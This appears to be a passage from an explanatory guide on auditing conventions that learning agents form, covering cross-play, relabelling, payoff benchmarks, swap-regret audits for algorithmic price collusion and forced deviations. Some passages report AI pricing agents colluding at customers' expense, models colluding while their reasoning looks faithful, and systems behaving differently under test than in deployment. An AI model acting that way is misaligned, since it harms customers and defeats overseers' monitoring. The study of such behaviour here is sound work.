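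The players can't tell the levers apart, so they choose at random in the first round. If their choices match, they will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Neither rule refers to a particular lever, so relabelling the levers changes neither rule. If the first choices differ, the players choose at random again. Two players who follow the same rule earn 0.5 on average, but a repeater paired with a switcher earns −0.5. Other-Play doesn't favour either rule, and separate training runs produced both. Cross-play would reveal the problem because it would pair some repeaters with switchers.

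Treutlein and colleagues added a fixed way of ranking tied strategies and proved that the result is optimal for agents that share an algorithm but no labels. But the designers would have to agree on the ranking in advance, and one ranking would often be as good as another. They therefore concluded that their formal problem did not capture the original aim. They suggested that designers should be able to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

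*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) has agents learn a wider set of relabellings. A relabelling qualifies if it turns good strategies into equally good ones, even if it changes how the game unfolds. With a different base method for Hanabi, cross-play scores averaged 4.02 without Other-Play, 8.61 with the 120 colour swaps and 21.64 with 11 learned relabellings. The method still fails in the two-lever game. With three levers, even the original Other-Play succeeds, because players that choose differently in the first round can both move to the lever that neither has used.

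In a cooking game, the learned relabellings raised the average cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because agents did worse with familiar partners, so a tester should report both scores and not just the gap.

Separate training runs usually share one program, whereas firms that build agents independently would each write their own. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play. The researchers wrote 22 versions of a training program for a cooperative game called Yokai, ran each with eight seeds, and kept the 11 versions whose agents played competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Varying only the seed was an adequate test in this case, though the study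 covers one game and one method.

Eight seeds may still be too few. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents. At least one of them would appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so a few unusual runs can dominate a cross-play average.

Swapping tags can also show what agents are responding to under an unequal rule. Suppose red agents demand 5 from each other and 4 from blue agents, and the designer gives one red agent a blue tag. If other red agents immediately lower their demands on the retagged agent, they are responding to its tag rather than its past behaviour. Their demands are better evidence than the retagged agent's earnings, because that agent may keep making the modest demands it learned as a red agent.

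### Compare payoffs with a benchmark

The designer next records what each agent receives, sorted by tag, role or owner, and what happens to people outside the game. The designer also sorts actions by recipient, because Lee's experiment showed that total counts can hide unequal treatment. Each figure is then compared with a benchmark. For a tagged group, this could be an equal split or the same group's earnings in runs without tags. For customers, it could be the competitive price.

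Averaging payoffs across runs can hide inequality between groups. If blue agents get 6 and red agents get 4 in half of the runs, and the reverse happens in the other half, both colours average 5, even though one group received 2 units less per deal in every run. The designer should therefore measure the size of the gap within each run and then average those sizes. Luck alone will produce some gap, so the designer should also compare the result with runs in which agents can't see the colour tags.

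Sellers' profits are an imperfect measure of customers' losses. The GPT-5 nano agents, for example, charged so much that their own profits fell below the competitive level.

### Audit a seller from its records

A regulator can't rerun a live market, and may not know the sellers' costs or how their software works. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that uses only one seller's records. The seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given the demand it faced. The measure is swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. For a seller with cost c that charges pₜ in round t, it is

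R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

Here T is the number of rounds, xₜ(p) is the seller's demand at price p in round t, and σ replaces each price with another one wherever it occurs. The regret is the extra profit per round from the best set of replacements.

Their example has two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, or neither if both are priced above their value. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. If the sellers collude at 0.60 and 0.66, the first seller sells to 34 per cent of buyers and earns 0.171 per buyer. It could earn 0.177 by charging 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006. A competitive seller's regret approaches zero as it learns, but the colluding seller's stays at about 0.006 for as long as the prices last.

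A weaker test would check only whether some single price would have earned more than the prices the seller used. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. Suppose the first seller can recognise buyers who value both products below 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns 0.178 per buyer, slightly more than any single price would bring. But if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60, its profit from the other buyers would rise from 0.158 to 0.171, so it fails the swap-regret test.

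This loophole can exist even without private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller gets the other's learning algorithm, which is of a common kind, to set high prices, and both sellers pass the weaker test. This can't happen if both sellers have low swap regret, so *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* recommends that regulators require low swap regret and leave firms free to design their own algorithms.

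#### What the seller would have sold at other prices

Records include sales only at the price the seller charged. To estimate demand at other prices, the 2024 audit has sellers choose prices partly at random and log the probabilities. If a seller charges 0.52 in 5 per cent of rounds, the audit counts each sale at that price twenty times, which makes the demand estimate correct on average.

That version requires every price to have some chance of appearing. The refined audit drops this requirement and pessimistically assumes that demand at an unused price would have been as high as at the next lower price the seller did use. If there is no lower one, it assumes that everyone would have bought. A seller that always charges 0.60 can't pass, because the audit assumes it could have sold to everyone at a slightly lower price.

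The audit can require billions of rounds of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, and each price the seller uses has at least a 5 per cent chance of appearing. With a regret threshold of 0.01, the audit needs about 7.3 billion rounds to guarantee the right answer 95 per cent of the time, according to the formula in the refined paper. Even that threshold is too loose to catch the colluding seller above. The formula covers the worst case, and less data may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the audit mainly suits online markets with very frequent sales.

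#### Unknown costs

Regulators often know only a range for a seller's cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in that range gives the lowest regret. If the first seller's cost were 0.26 instead of 0.1, charging 0.60 would be its best reply to a rival's price of 0.66, and its regret would be zero.

Learning algorithms can pass this way without their owners deceiving anyone. In simulations with the same costs and buyers, Q-learning sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was possible. Hartline and colleagues suggest that investigators study the market to narrow the range of possible costs. Firms that supply pricing software could also log the costs their clients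 enter.

A badly designed algorithm can fail the audit without colluding. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable because firms can easily obtain algorithms that pass.

### Hide the tags

A designer can test whether an unequal rule depends on tags by hiding the tags from agents but keeping them in the records. If the gap between the groups disappears, agents were using the tags. If it persists, the groups may differ in some other way, such as their fallback options, or agents may be recognising group members by other clues, such as the names that Chen's agents remembered.

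The designer can check for such clues by testing whether a simple program can predict the hidden tags from what agents still see. Hiding the tags from the start in some runs is also useful for testing whether the rule would emerge without them, as is hiding them halfway through in others to test whether established habits can survive.

Equal payoffs don't prove that hiding the tags has helped. In the demand game, agents without tags may settle into the mixture of demands for 4 and 6, where both groups average 4. This closes the gap but leaves the group that used to receive 4 no better off.

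### Force one deviation

The designer makes one agent briefly break the rule, then compares the result with a copy of the same run in which that agent follows it. The comparison shows whether other agents change their behaviour, how much the rule-breaker loses and whether the agents return to the rule. Calvano and colleagues found their temporary price war this way, by forcing one agent to cut its price.

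A deviator can lose without anyone punishing it. An agent that uses the wrong name misses a match even if its partners don't change their behavior. Similarly, a rival may lower its price to maximize its current profit rather than to punish. In the standard pricing market, a seller that cares only about today's profit would charge about 1.66 against a rival at 1.92. If the rival cut its price to 1.66, the seller's best reply would fall to about 1.55.

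*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that most fully competitive markets respond to price cuts in this way. A price so low that the punisher also loses by charging it is stronger evidence of punishment. But responses that cost the punisher nothing can sometimes sustain collusion too, so the review suggests also looking for sellers that pass up an obvious short-term gain from a lower price. A regret audit measures something close to this.

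Prices may be too high even if no seller retaliates against a price cut, and *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) treats this case as separate from collusion. For example, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a seller that prices in a fixed random pattern, so forcing a rival to cut its price would reveal no threat from that seller.

Reading agents' written reasoning is not a reliable test for collusion. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Faithful yet Collusive* that models can collude even when their reasoning accurately describes their pricing.

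### Four rules compared

The table applies the procedure to two equally good names, a 6–4 split between red and blue agents, a price of 1.92 in the standard market, and the taboo on a harmless berry. The rows on naming, shares, and prices assume that agents behave as the earlier models predict.

| Step | Naming convention | Unequal split by tag | Collusive price | Harmless-berry taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
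| Rerun | 1 bit | Which tag loses: 1 bit. Whether either loses: 0 | Exact price: up to 5.5 bits. Whether customers overpay: 0 if all runs collude | 4.5 bits if the group picks a berry at random |
| Swap labels | The winning name swaps | The smaller share moves to the other tag | Swapping sellers' names changes nothing | Another harmless colour works equally well |
| Compare payoffs | All agents earn the same | One group gets 4, compared with 5 under an equal split | Customers pay 1.92, compared with 1.47 under competition | The group does better for part of training |
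| Hide tags | No tags to hide | The 6–4 rule can't form | No tags, but hiding rivals' prices makes threats harder | Hiding the mark on offenders prevents targeted punishment |
| Force a deviation | The deviator misses a match | A red agent that demands 5 gets nothing | A price war may follow | Others punish the offender |
| Conclusion | Harmless, unless the name matters to outsiders | Arbitrary and unfair | Harmful to customers | Arbitrary, with an indirect benefit |

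Agents can retaliate when another agent departs from either the collusive price or the berry taboo, but only the collusive price mainly serves to take money from outsiders. The unequal split harms one group without any retaliation. Forcing an agent to deviate therefore helps explain why a rule lasts, but finding out whether the rule does harm requires comparing payoffs.

The taboo is the hardest of the four to judge because its benefit appeared only in the middle of training, so a test at the end could miss it.

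### High entropy and unfair shares

An unequal split can score higher for arbitrariness than a harmless convention, even though one group does badly in every run. Suppose each agent carries one of eight tags, and in each run early luck determines which tag gets only 4 units in every deal with the others. If each tag is equally likely to lose, the entropy is 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two file formats. Sixteen tags would give 4 bits.

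The agents hold a single lottery to decide which tag loses, then apply its result to every later deal. Someone might defend this as fair because every tag has the same chance of losing before the run begins, but the resulting inequality grows with each deal. With two tags, 100 deals between a red agent and a blue agent leave one with 600 units and the other with 400. An equal split would have given them 500 each without reducing the total.

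A designer could keep the 6–4 split and remove most of this inequality by choosing at random, for each deal, which agent demands 6. Over many deals, both agents would average 5. Each random choice would be as arbitrary as the original choice of colour, but no group would always lose.

### What no test settles

These tests can measure how far a rule is from each benchmark, but they can't establish which benchmark is fair, so someone has to justify the choice. The 6–4 rule harms red agents if the benchmark is an equal split, but not if it is the mixture without tags. An equal split may be the wrong standard if blue agents contributed more to the joint order.

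Even the competitive price is open to dispute. Economists usually calculate it from a Nash equilibrium, in which one seller's choice reveals nothing about another's. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms can't always reach such an outcome. In some games, players that learn well inevitably generate useful information about one another. Sellers with no swap regret approach the alternative benchmark, a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one given the information it reflects.

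Learners reach a Nash equilibrium in some pricing games, so the usual benchmark still has some use despite this result. But Hartline and colleagues argue that rules against all implicit exchange of information, including recent laws in California and New York, may also prevent algorithms from learning to compete.

A test also cannot decide who counts as affected. A payoff comparison covers only the parties someone thought to include. Tests of the agents alone would have missed both the newcomer that could read only format B and the hospital staff whom the default pronoun described wrongly. The designer can look for such parties by tracing who relies on the agents' output and who bears the consequences of their decisions, but has to judge how far to follow the effects. Where interests conflict, as they do between sellers and customers, the designer must also decide how much weight to give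 each side's losses.

Agents may also behave differently in deployment than in simulation. Hartline and colleagues give several reasons to doubt tests of pricing software on invented inputs. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, and real markets may produce ones that no tester expected. Firms can also hide bad behaviour from a test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions.

Good simulation results don't prove that a test rules out harmful outcomes. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which two standard algorithms that meet the weaker, single-price regret test both reliably reached competitive prices. But the paper also proves that prices can be arbitrarily high even when algorithms meet this test.

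An audit of deployment records avoids this problem but doesn't allow most of the other steps. A regulator can calculate what a seller would have earned at another price that day, but can't restart the market to see whether different prices would have emerged. Rerunning and relabelling require a copy of the system, and the results are only as reliable as the copy's match to the real agents, their records and the partners they meet. Earlier results may no longer apply after a change of model, prompt or partner.
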